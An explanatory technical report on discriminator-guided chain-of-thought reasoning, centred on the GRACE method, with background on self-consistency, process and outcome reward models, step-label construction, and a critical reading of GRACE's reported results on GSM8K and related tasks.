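# Discriminator-guided chain-of-thought reasoning: checking a language model's intermediate steps with a separate model

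## Written reasoning and the idea of a separate checker

Discriminator-guided chain-of-thought reasoning aims to improve a language model's answers by pairing it with a second model. The first model, the generator, writes out its reasoning step by step and then gives an answer. The second model scores each step, with higher scores for steps that look correct. It is called a discriminator because it separates two classes, here correct and incorrect steps. A discriminator is one kind of checker, which in this report means any separate model or program that judges the generator's reasoning. Many papers call a checker a "verifier" or "reward model". *GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) used the phrase "discriminator-guided chain-of-thought reasoning" for a system in which the discriminator picks each next step as the solution is written. Other checkers read only finished solutions,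 or supply a reward signal while the generator is being trained.

### How a model reasons in writing

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

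A model prompted for the answer alone has to produce it straight away. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out. Large models then wrote their own steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent chains that made no sense. When the worked examples put the steps after the answer, or when the models printed a row of dots instead of steps, they did about as well as with no reasoning. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a simple instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can be enough without worked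 examples.

One GSM8K problem will serve as the example from here on. James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. How many metres does he run in a week? A good solution has two lines:

1. 3 × 60 = 180 metres each time he goes out.
2. 180 × 3 = 540 metres a week.

Each line is a step, which a checker scores separately. The prefix is the text written so far, so when the generator starts line 2, the prefix is line 1. The trace is the whole text, including the answer, 540.

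If $q$ is the question and $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the steps, the generator gives the trace the probability

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}),$$

and the probability of each step is in turn a product over its tokens. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. A wrong first line, once written, becomes part of the prefix on which every later line depends.

### Probable steps that are wrong

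The first figure of the GRACE paper shows that a language model can assign higher probability to wrong reasoning steps than to a correct one. Khalifa and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a GSM8K question about orange drink with a correct partial solution, and ranked candidate next steps by their average token probability. Three wrong steps scored 0.89, 0.80 and 0.77, while the correct step scored 0.47. Greedy decoding would very likely produce a wrong step here, and random sampling would do so more often than not.

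They attribute the problem to how language models are trained. A model learns to predict the next word of existing text, an objective that does not specifically favour sound reasoning. Further training on reference solutions helps, but the model can overfit to them and then give low probability to correct solutions that proceed differently.

A single figure, picked to make a point, is thin evidence that the problem is general. Better evidence comes from work on a method that uses no checker. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 traces per question, ignored the reasoning in them and took the most frequent final answer. With $a_i$ for the answer of trace $i$, out of $m$ traces, the rule is

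$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The bet behind self-consistency is that sound lines of reasoning meet at the same answer while mistakes scatter. With PaLM-540B, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues then tried weighting each vote by the probability that the generator had given to the trace. This should have helped if the generator gave higher probabilities to correct traces. Accuracy was 59.9% with the raw probabilities and 74.1% with probabilities adjusted for the length of the trace, which was no better than counting every trace once. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for different traces, so the weights had little effect. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues conclude that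 the model "cannot distinguish well between correct solutions and wrong solutions", and that this explains why earlier teams had trained separate models to rank solutions. However, the experiment tested only the token probabilities of a 2022 model, and the same network might hold usable information about correctness in some other form.

Voting needs answers that a program can match exactly, and it fails when the most common answer is wrong. On the sprint problem, the most common answer from FLAN-T5-Large, a small Google model that Khalifa and colleagues used as a generator, was 1,260, which is 180 multiplied by the seven days of a week, so self-consistency returned that wrong answer. Voting also ignores the steps, so a trace that reaches 540 by luck counts as much as one that reaches it through correct steps. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents self-consistency as the alternative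 to a learned verifier for this reason, since it counts answers "instead of scoring the reasoning process". The two methods can also be combined, and *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes sampling several chains and then applying a verifier to the most common answer.

### What a learned checker receives and returns

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two kinds of learned checker on GSM8K.

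- An outcome reward model receives the problem and a complete solution, and returns one score, its estimate of the chance that the final answer is correct.
- A process reward model, or PRM, receives the problem and a prefix, and returns a score for whether the steps so far are correct.

Training labels for the process model take more human work than those for the outcome model. For the outcome model, a program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. For the process model, Uesato and colleagues had people read the solutions and mark the first major mistake, if there was one. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every step from the mark onwards as incorrect, even if a later step's arithmetic was right. They collected labels for 1,560 solutions.

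In practice, the two kinds of model overlap more than their definitions suggest. The outcome model in this study also made a prediction after every step, although it was trained on labels for the final answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learns to recognise sound steps because this is easier than working out the answer. They warn against generalising from this result, because bad steps seldom lead to the right answer in maths but may do so more often in other fields.

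### Four questions about the same trace

"Correct" can mean several things when applied to written reasoning, and papers in this field do not always distinguish between them. In the sprint problem, FLAN-T5-Large guided by GRACE wrote that James runs 3 × 60 = 180 metres a week, and then that he runs 180 × 3 = 540 metres a week. Khalifa and colleagues list this solution among their successes. Its arithmetic and final answer are correct, but its first step is wrong because 180 metres is the distance James runs in one session, not in a week.

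The final answer of 540 is correct, since it matches the reference. On GSM8K, where all answers are whole numbers, a program can check this by comparing two strings.

A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. The first line is invalid because it gives 180 metres as James's weekly total, when that is the distance for one outing. It also contradicts the second line, where the weekly total is 540 metres.

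Whether a step helps the generator reach the right answer is a separate matter, and it depends on which generator is writing. Call the value of a prefix, $V$, the probability that the generator, continuing from there, arrives at the correct answer. The advantage of a step is the change it brings:

$$A(s_t) = V(q, s_1,\dots,s_t) - V(q, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}).$$

The false first line may well have had a positive advantage, because it introduced the needed number, 180. It did not guarantee success, since the trace that ended in 1,260 began with the same line, so the value of that prefix lies between 0 and 1. Conversely, a valid line such as "A week has 7 days" could lower the value of the prefix if it leads a weak generator to multiply by 7.

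The written steps also may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. In the sprint example, the network may have treated 180 as the distance for one outing and worded it badly, or it may have followed a familiar pattern of multiplying the numbers in the question. Both would produce the same two lines, so the trace can't show which happened. Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as a window that suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and left a full account of the computation as an open question. Uesato and colleagues were more cautious, writing that most of the reasoning happens in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and that the written steps need not represent it. A checker that reads only the text has no access to those numbers, so finding out whether a trace is faithful in this sense requires a different kind of test.

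Researchers sometimes merge two of these questions in the definitions they give human graders. Uesato and colleagues define a major mistake as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the writer must undo to reach the correct solution. The first half of the definition concerns validity, and the second concerns getting to the answer. The sprint trace contains a major mistake only by the first half. Khalifa and colleagues used this definition for one of their measurements. For another, they asked annotators whether the solution so far would still lead to the correct final answer, and reported the result as the correctness of the steps. The two readings probably agree on most grade-school problems. Where they differ, the meaning of a checker's score depends on how its makers collected the labels.

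### Measuring the steps

One measure that recurs in this literature is trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one major mistake. Uesato and colleagues left out solutions with wrong answers because they wanted to measure the errors that comparing final answers misses. A teacher who wants to show a pupil a worked solution can easily discard those that end in the wrong number, but can't use the final answer to filter out those that reach the right number through bad reasoning.

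Wei and colleagues read 50 traces from LaMDA-137B that ended in the right answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence. Uesato and colleagues, using different graders and a broader definition of a mistake, estimated that PaLM-540B had a trace error of 14%, meaning the share of right-answer traces that contain a mistake. Their own experiments show why trace error is worth measuring. They trained one generator only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate human solutions. With majority voting, the two had similar shares of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%, but trace error was 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second. These trace-error estimates are rough. Depending on whether both graders or only one must identify a mistake, the first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%, so the ranges overlap considerably.

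Prefix correctness applies to all solutions, whatever their final answer, and records after each step whether everything so far is correct. After one mistake, every later prefix counts as incorrect, so a four-step trace with its first mistake at step three has two correct prefixes out of four. This measure needs far more labels than trace error does, and Khalifa and colleagues gave most of the grading to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. They first tested it against human labels on 280 prefixes, where it reached a macro F1 score of about 89%. (For each class, F1 combines the share of prefixes given that label that deserve it with the share of prefixes deserving it that receive it. Macro F1 is the average over the two classes.) That is good agreement, but the model makes enough errors to obscure small differences between methods.

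### Where a checker can act

A checker can act while the solution is being written, as in GRACE. The generator proposes several candidates for the next step, the checker scores them, and the best one joins the prefix. This can stop a mistake before later steps build on it, but the checker has to judge unfinished work and can only choose among the steps the generator proposes. When Uesato and colleagues briefly tried this approach a year before GRACE, the share of wrong answers was one to two percentage points higher than when the checker ranked complete solutions.

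The checker can also act after the generator has written a batch of complete traces, by selecting among them or weighting their votes. This can only help if at least one trace reaches the right answer. Using 96 traces per problem and a generator trained on human solutions, Uesato and colleagues cut the share of wrong answers from 22.3% with plain majority voting to 14.8% with an outcome reward model and 14.1% with a process reward model.

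The last place to use a checker is in training, where its scores determine which traces or steps the generator learns from. Uesato and colleagues had the outcome model pick the best of 96 solutions to each training problem, trained the generator on those solutions and repeated the cycle. With greedy decoding and no checker at answer time, this reduced the share of wrong answers from 41.1% to 31.2%. When the checker also ranked 96 traces at answer time, training reduced the share much less, from 14.8% to 12.7%.

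## GRACE: choosing each next step with a trained discriminator

GRACE stands for "Guiding chain-of-thought ReAsoning with a CorrectnEss Discriminator". Khalifa and colleagues released it in May 2023. It leaves the generator unchanged and uses the discriminator only to choose among the steps the generator proposes. Two unrelated papers from 2026 also use the name. *GRACE: Reinforcement Learning for Grounded Response and Abstention under Contextual Evidence* presents a method for training models to answer from supplied evidence, and *GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* presents a test set.

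### Steering text with a classifier

The method grew out of research on controlling the style and topic of generated text. Suppose that a language model gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$, and that someone wants only texts with an attribute $a$, such as a positive tone. Retraining the model for each attribute is expensive. Bayes' rule offers a cheaper way:

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x).$$

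The language model already supplies $p(x)$, and a small classifier can supply $p(a \mid x)$ by estimating how likely a text is to have the attribute.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied this rule in a system called PPLM. Before each new token, the system computes which small changes to the generator's internal activations would raise the classifier's score, and shifts the activations in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times. The generator then computes its next-token probabilities from the shifted activations. The classifier was either a list of topic words or a single layer with about a thousand parameters, while the generator, a version of GPT-2, had 345 million. The system also had to pull the text back towards the unmodified model's probabilities, because otherwise the text soon turned into unrealistic word sequences that scored well with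 the classifier.

All these adjustments made PPLM slow: with a larger GPT-2, it took 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 without guidance. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) reduced this to 0.095 seconds in *GeDi*. They trained a small language model to write two opposite kinds of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. If this model gives a word a higher probability when writing a positive review than when writing a negative one, the word is evidence that the text is positive. Bayes' rule converts the comparison into a probability that the text is positive. Two passes through the small model are enough to score every word in the vocabulary.

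GRACE follows most closely the version by Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, who applied Bayes' rule to one token at a time:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto p(a \mid x_{1:i})\, p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

Their classifier reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute. They trained it by giving every prefix of a text the label of the whole text. This lets the guided model do some planning. In one test, the generator had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a rhyming line of exactly ten syllables. To rhyme with "fear", the guided model wrote "pretty" before "clear", so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

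### From tokens to steps

PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE steer generation at every token. That works for tone or topic, which single words can convey, but it is hard to define what makes a single token correct. In the line "180 × 3 = 540", for example, the opening "1" is neither right nor wrong. GRACE therefore lets the generator finish a whole step before the discriminator scores it.

GRACE also differs from FUDGE by scoring whether the newest step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it, instead of forecasting the outcome. This score is closer to a measure of validity. If the attribute were "the final answer is correct", FUDGE's classifier would estimate the value of the prefix, which depends on how well the generator continues. GRACE's discriminator doesn't detect when a valid step doesn't help reach the answer, so some later decoding rules add a forecast of success.

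### Deriving the score

Let $c$ mean that the next step $s_t$ is correct, and write $r$ for the prefix $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$. The aim is to draw the next step from the generator's distribution restricted to correct steps. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(s_t \mid q, r, c) = \frac{p(s_t \mid q, r)\; p(c \mid q, r, s_t)}{p(c \mid q, r)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate step, so it drops out of any comparison between them. The first factor in the numerator is the generator's own probability, $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$. The second is the probability that the candidate is correct, which nobody knows, and Khalifa and colleagues replace it with the exponential of the discriminator's score $D$:

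$$p(s_t \mid q, r, c) \propto p_{\mathrm{LM}}(s_t \mid q, r)\cdot \exp\big(D(q, r, s_t)\big).$$

A good next step, on this formula, is one that the generator finds likely and the discriminator scores highly.

The last substitution is exact only if $D$ equals the logarithm of the probability of correctness, up to a constant shared by all candidates. Khalifa and colleagues treat this as part of the discriminator's definition, but their training method does not enforce it. They also assume that the prefix is correct, so that only the newest step needs checking, but decoding does not guarantee this. Once an incorrect step is selected, the discriminator has to score the remaining steps after an incorrect prefix, which its training was meant to exclude.

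### Making training examples out of wrong solutions

Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each solution. GRACE doesn't use these human labels, which makes it one of several attempts to obtain step labels more cheaply. It needs wrong solutions from a generator and one reference solution for each problem.

Khalifa and colleagues sampled roughly 100,000 solutions with wrong final answers for each task (their appendix gives 80,000). A wrong final answer means that at least one step must be wrong. They also tried creating wrong steps by editing the reference solutions, but this did not improve the discriminator. The edits were easy to spot and did not resemble the mistakes a language model makes.

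The next task is to find the wrong step. Comparing line 1 with line 1 and line 2 with line 2 fails as soon as the sampled solution skips or adds a line. GRACE uses the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists have used since 1970 to line up two protein sequences by inserting gaps. Here the sequences consist of reasoning steps. A separate model turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Pairing sampled step $d_i$ with reference step $g_j$ costs one minus their similarity, and leaving a step without a partner costs a fixed amount $\kappa$. The program fills in a table in which $L_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ sampled steps with the first $j$ reference steps:

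$$L_{i,j} = \min\big(L_{i-1,j-1} + 1 - \mathrm{sim}(d_i, g_j),\;\; L_{i-1,j} + \kappa,\;\; L_{i,j-1} + \kappa\big).$$

Pairing two steps adds no penalty if they are similar enough. The program finds the alignment by tracing the path with the lowest total penalty back through the table. If that total is too high, the program discards the sampled solution.

The program then goes through the alignment from the beginning, building a prefix that it treats as correct. Each position falls into one of three cases.

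- A step is missing if the reference has it and the sampled solution does not. The program adds the reference step to the prefix and moves on.
- A step is extra if the sampled solution has it and the reference does not. The program saves a training pair in which the extra step is the wrong continuation and the next reference step is the right one.
- Two steps are comparable if the alignment pairs them. The program compares the numbers after their equals signs. If these agree, the sampled step joins the prefix. If they differ, the program saves a training pair, with the sampled step as the wrong continuation and the reference step as the right one, and stops.

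Stopping at the first mismatch keeps detected errors out of the prefixes. Two of the six tasks, which involve coin flips and swapped objects, have no numbers to compare, so a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another makes the comparison.

In the sprint problem, such labels can miss an invalid step. If the two-line solution from the previous section is the reference and the trace that ended in 1,260 is the wrong solution, both first lines produce 180. The program therefore accepts the sampled line, "He runs 3*60= 180 meters a week", as part of a correct prefix, although the false "a week" makes it invalid. The second lines produce 540 and 1,260, and the program saves that pair. From it, the discriminator would learn to prefer multiplying by 3 but would learn nothing about the error in the first line. This may be why the same false line appears in GRACE's own solution.

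The program can also label valid steps as wrong. If the reference began by working out that James runs 3 × 3 = 9 sprints a week, and the alignment paired that line with "3 × 60 = 180 metres each time he goes out", the program would compare 180 with 9 and reject the second line. It also labels every extra step as wrong, even a true one such as "A week has 7 days". The labels therefore partly measure how closely a step follows the reference. This is awkward because the GRACE paper criticises fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) for making generators overfit to reference solutions.

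The reference solutions are also less reliable for four of the six tasks, which come with only final answers. For these tasks, Khalifa and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write up to 20 solutions per question, removed those with the wrong answer and picked one of the rest at random. A solution chosen this way can still contain an invalid step.

### Training on pairs

The discriminator is the encoder half of FLAN-T5-Large, the part that reads text, with about 340 million parameters. A small network on top turns its output into a score between −1 and 1. For a training pair with right continuation $s^+$ and wrong continuation $s^-$, let

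$$\delta = D(q, r, s^+) - D(q, r, s^-).$$

Training minimises the max-margin loss, which is the sum over all pairs of

$$\max(0,\; \zeta - \delta),$$

with the margin $\zeta$ set to 1. If the right step scores 0.2 and the wrong one −0.1, then $\delta$ is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7, so training pushes the two scores apart. If they score 0.6 and −0.6, the gap exceeds the margin, the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone.

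This training is called contrastive because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two continuations of the same prefix. The decoder needs only this difference, since it compares candidates for the same position. However, the loss does not make $\exp(D)$ a probability. Once the difference reaches 1, training no longer distinguishes a slightly doubtful step from an absurd one.

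The choice of loss made a large difference. Khalifa and colleagues trained the discriminator with three losses and measured the accuracy of FLAN-T5-Large on the GSM8K development set, which they used for tuning. Of the two losses based on pairs, max-margin gave 38.2% and the ranking loss that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT gave 37.6%. Binary cross-entropy, which trains the model to label each step separately as correct or incorrect, gave only 16.8%. On the test set, the same generator reached 27.5% when it chose among the candidates using its own probabilities. The two sets contain different questions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the cross-entropy discriminator was pushing the generator towards wrong steps.

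### Choosing a step

To write a step, the generator samples $J$ candidates, 20 for FLAN-T5 and 10 for LLaMA. In most tasks it draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Each candidate then receives the score

$$(1-\beta)\,\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(s_t \mid q, r) + \beta\, D(q, r, s_t),$$

where $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the discriminator's weight. The candidate with the highest score joins the prefix. The process repeats until the generator gives an answer or reaches a limit, which is eight steps on GSM8K. On the maths tasks, a calculator works out the results of arithmetic operations.

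Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator has written the first line of the sprint solution and there are two candidates for the second. Candidate A multiplies 180 by 7. It has a log-probability of −0.5 and the lowest possible discriminator score, −1. Candidate B multiplies 180 by 3. It has a log-probability of −2.0 and the highest possible discriminator score, 1. The generator assigns A about four and a half times the probability of B.

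| $\beta$ | Score of A | Score of B | Chosen step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −2.00 | A |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | −1.10 | A |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.50 | B |
| 0.7 | −0.85 | 0.10 | B |

B overtakes A where $-2 + 3\beta$ exceeds $-0.5 - 0.5\beta$, which happens once $\beta$ passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

Dividing the whole score by $1-\beta$ leaves the ranking unchanged and shows that the rule ranks steps by $p_{\mathrm{LM}} \cdot \exp(D)^{\beta/(1-\beta)}$, which matches the derived formula only at $\beta = 0.5$. Because $D$ runs from −1 to 1, the discriminator at $\beta = 0.5$ can move the right step above a wrong one only if the generator gives the wrong step less than about 7.4 times the right step's probability. At $\beta = 0.7$, which Khalifa and colleagues used for GSM8K, the limit is about 106 times. GeDi has a similar exponent. Yang and Klein noted that such a weight would be trivial to add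 to FUDGE, but left it out because it departs from Bayes' rule.

The decoder departs from the derivation in two further ways. It always takes the top-scoring candidate, whereas the derivation describes a distribution to sample from. It also counts the generator's probability twice, because that probability determines which candidates enter the pool and then helps to rank them. To approximate the derived distribution from such a pool, the decoder would pick candidates at random in proportion to $\exp(D)$ alone. The derivation explains the rule's general form, but the reason to use the rule itself is how well it performs.

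Khalifa and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each task and generator, choosing values from 0.5 to 0.8. Accuracy rose as $\beta$ increased from zero, then fell when $\beta$ came too close to 1. They interpret the drop as a sign that the generator's probabilities carry useful information about reasoning. Similarly, PPLM's text deteriorated when only the classifier's score counted. With 20 candidates to choose from, the discriminator sometimes gives its top score to a step it has overrated, and the generator's probability can provide a second check.

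### Accuracy of the final answers

The experiments used three generators. FLAN-T5-Large, with 778 million parameters, performed poorly when given only worked examples, so Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it on each task. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B received six worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Besides GSM8K, the maths tasks were SVAMP and MultiArith, which contain elementary word problems, and MathQA-Gain, which covers profit and loss and has short programs as solutions. The experiments also included Coin Flip, in which the generator tracks which side of a coin faces up, and Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks who holds what after three swaps.

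The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on the test sets. "Generator only" means sampling candidates as in GRACE but setting $\beta$ to zero. The verifier is an outcome reward model that picks one complete solution. The verifier and self-consistency used 40 samples with FLAN-T5 and 20 with LLaMA.

| Generator and task | Greedy | Generator only | Verifier | Self-consistency | GRACE | GRACE with self-consistency |
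|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large, GSM8K | 26.9 | 27.5 | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| FLAN-T5-Large, SVAMP | 54.5 | 53.1 | 45.9 | 61.8 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| FLAN-T5-Large, MathQA-Gain | 76.5 | 52.9 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| FLAN-T5-Large, Shuffled Objects | 78.7 | 80.0 | – | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, GSM8K | 12.9 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 20.7 | 16.2 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, SVAMP | 32.8 | 39.6 | 26.1 | 52.4 | 49.7 | 55.6 |
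| LLaMA-7B, MultiArith | 54.0 | 57.9 | 46.4 | 78.9 | 84.9 | 94.6 |
| LLaMA-13B, Shuffled Objects | 29.3 | 28.4 | – | 29.8 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| LLaMA-13B, Coin Flip | 62.7 | 69.0 | – | 65.5 | 77.7 | 78.3 |

GRACE beat greedy decoding in all nine rows. It also beat the generator-only setting in all nine, so the gain comes from the discriminator and not from having more candidates. GRACE alone beat self-consistency in seven of the nine rows, sometimes narrowly, and lost to it with LLaMA-7B on GSM8K and SVAMP. Khalifa and colleagues write that GRACE outperformed self-consistency in that SVAMP comparison, but their figures are 49.7% for GRACE and 52.4% for self-consistency.

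A few of the printed gains also don't match the accuracies. On MathQA-Gain, GRACE improved on greedy decoding by 7.6 points, not the printed 6.0. In the same column, GRACE with self-consistency improved on plain self-consistency by 5.5 points; the printed 0.7 is its lead over the verifier. With LLaMA-7B, the gain over greedy decoding is 16.9 points on SVAMP, not 17.3, and 3.3 points on GSM8K, not the 5.4 in the paper's introduction. None of these errors changes which method scored higher.

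GRACE combined with voting beat plain self-consistency in every row, and by more than 10 points on GSM8K with LLaMA-7B. The comparison is uneven, though, because it counts finished solutions, and each one takes far more computation to produce with GRACE. With 20 candidates per step, FLAN-T5 generates about as much text for one GRACE solution as for 20 ordinary ones. A single GRACE solution therefore needs about half the text of self-consistency with 40 samples, which makes its slight lead on GSM8K more impressive. For the same number of votes, GRACE with self-consistency needs about 20 times as much text as plain self-consistency, or 10 times with LLaMA. Khalifa and colleagues call GRACE more sample-efficient based on a plot that also counts finished solutions, so the plot can't show whether GRACE makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

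LLaMA-7B gained much more on MultiArith than on GSM8K. MultiArith is easier, but it was also the only task for which Khalifa and colleagues trained the discriminator on LLaMA's own mistakes. For the other tasks, they saved time by reusing discriminators trained on FLAN-T5's wrong solutions. A discriminator may work better when it is trained on errors from the generator it guides, but a comparison between two different tasks can't establish that.

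The verifier did worse than greedy decoding in five of its six rows, all except MathQA-Gain. Khalifa and colleagues suspected the training set was the cause, because it counted solutions with invalid steps as correct whenever the final answer was right. When they used only reference solutions as correct examples on GSM8K, the verifier improved but stayed below both self-consistency and GRACE. Uesato and colleagues had found outcome models useful on the same benchmark, so the poor results are probably due more to this verifier's small size and training samples than to outcome models in general.

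### Correctness of the steps

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the steps improved along with the answers. On GSM8K, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the grader, 46.5% of prefixes were correct under greedy decoding, 51.0% under self-consistency and 53.5% under GRACE. Adding voting to GRACE raised the figure to 54.8%.

To measure trace error, a person checked for major mistakes in the solutions to 200 questions that both greedy decoding and GRACE had answered correctly. Trace error fell from 9.0% with greedy decoding (18 solutions) to 5.0% with GRACE (10 solutions). Two annotators first graded 100 solutions and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), then one of them graded all 400. The sample is small, though. If the two sets of solutions were independent samples, a difference of eight would be about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce.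 When GPT-3.5-turbo did the grading, on about 300 questions, the drop was smaller, from 7.0% to 5.2%.

Even with GRACE, some solutions reached the right answer through flawed steps. In one GSM8K problem, Liam has made $63 selling lemonade, Mitchell has sold 21 lemonades at $4 each, and the task is to find how much more Mitchell made. Guided by GRACE, LLaMA-7B wrote that Liam made 63/4 = 15.8 dollars, then that Liam sold 21 × 4 = 84 lemonades, and finally that Mitchell made 84 − 63 = 21 dollars more. The final answer is correct, but the first step divides Liam's earnings by Mitchell's price, and the second attributes Mitchell's sales to Liam and labels a dollar amount as lemonades.

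### Transfer and size

Many tasks have no reference solutions for training a discriminator, so Khalifa and colleagues trained discriminators on one task and applied them to another. With the GSM8K discriminator, accuracy was 8% lower in relative terms on SVAMP and 7% lower on MultiArith than with discriminators trained on those tasks, but still higher than with greedy decoding. With the SVAMP discriminator, accuracy on MultiArith was 26.6% lower than with one trained on MultiArith. SVAMP has only 432 training questions, against 6,400 for GSM8K, and they require simpler reasoning. All three tasks are school arithmetic, so the experiment does not show transfer to a different kind of reasoning.

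The discriminator's size mattered more on harder problems. With LLaMA-7B on MultiArith, a discriminator with 110 million parameters was enough to beat self-consistency by 0.7 points. On GSM8K, that discriminator and an even smaller one performed poorly.

### Limits of the method

If every step that the generator samples is wrong, GRACE adds a wrong step to the prefix. Khalifa and colleagues say this probably explains the weak result with LLaMA-13B on Shuffled Objects, where each question has three possible answers and 34.4% is barely better than guessing. The decoder also can't return to an earlier step, so any wrong step it adds stays in the solution.

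GRACE needs a written reference solution for every training problem. It also needs the generator's token probabilities, which are unavailable for some commercial models. Sampling and scoring the candidates slows down every step, and the relative overhead is greatest for small generators. The discriminator is about one-twentieth the size of LLaMA-7B but almost half the size of FLAN-T5-Large.

All three generators were small and weak even by 2023 standards. The best GSM8K result, 36.3%, is less than half the 74.4% that PaLM-540B had reached a year earlier with self-consistency alone. A stronger generator makes fewer and less obvious mistakes, which a discriminator trained on FLAN-T5's errors may not detect.

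## Where step labels come from

GRACE's discriminator learned from labels that partly measured how closely a step followed a reference solution. Training fits every checker's scores to its labels, so a high score means only that the step resembles steps with good labels. Most later checkers take their labels from people who read the steps, from sampled continuations of a prefix, or from the final answer alone. These labels measure different things, although papers often call all of them "step correctness".

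### Validity, value and advantage

The validity of a step depends only on the problem and the text before it. The value of a prefix, $V$, also depends on which generator continues it. Papers on advantage usually borrow the notation of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, spell out the translation. The state $s$ is the question together with the prefix, and the action $a$ is the next step. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of reaching the correct answer after adding step $a$. Then

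$$V(s) = \sum_a p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so $Q(s,a)$ is the value of that longer prefix, and the advantage is the change in value defined earlier. The formula also implies that the generator's own steps have an average advantage of zero, so a step scores above zero only if it is better than the generator's average step from that prefix.

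The sprint problem shows how the three targets come apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator solves it from scratch 30% of the time and writes these lines:

| Step | Valid? | Value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| James runs 3 sprints each time he goes out. | yes | 0.300 | 0 |
| 3 × 60 = 180 metres a week. | no | 0.375 | +0.075 |
| No, 180 metres is one outing. He goes out 3 times, so 180 × 3 = 540. | yes | 0.975 | +0.600 |

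The first line is valid but useless because it repeats the question. The second is wrong, but it has a higher advantage than the first because it introduces the number 180. The third line corrects the error. A checker trained on validity should reject the second line, while one trained on advantage should slightly prefer it to the first. Both checkers could be called process reward models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two meanings in a footnote.

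### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected the best-known human labels, PRM800K, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A generator based on GPT-4 wrote solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a particular route.

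A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step had to meet those conditions and also make progress towards the solution. Everything else was negative. Positive and neutral steps therefore differed in usefulness, while neutral and negative steps differed mostly in validity. Lightman and colleagues got the best results by treating neutral steps as positive when they turned the labels into scores, so the finished checker's scores mostly reflected validity. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar scale, with "OK" for correct but redundant steps and "GOOD" only for steps that show a sensible direction.

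The usefulness of a step is hard to judge consistently. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a frontier model audited the labels that QwQ-32B had given to the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering. Agreement was high on answer steps, with a kappa of 0.82, but the kappa was only 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added useful information. The second figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

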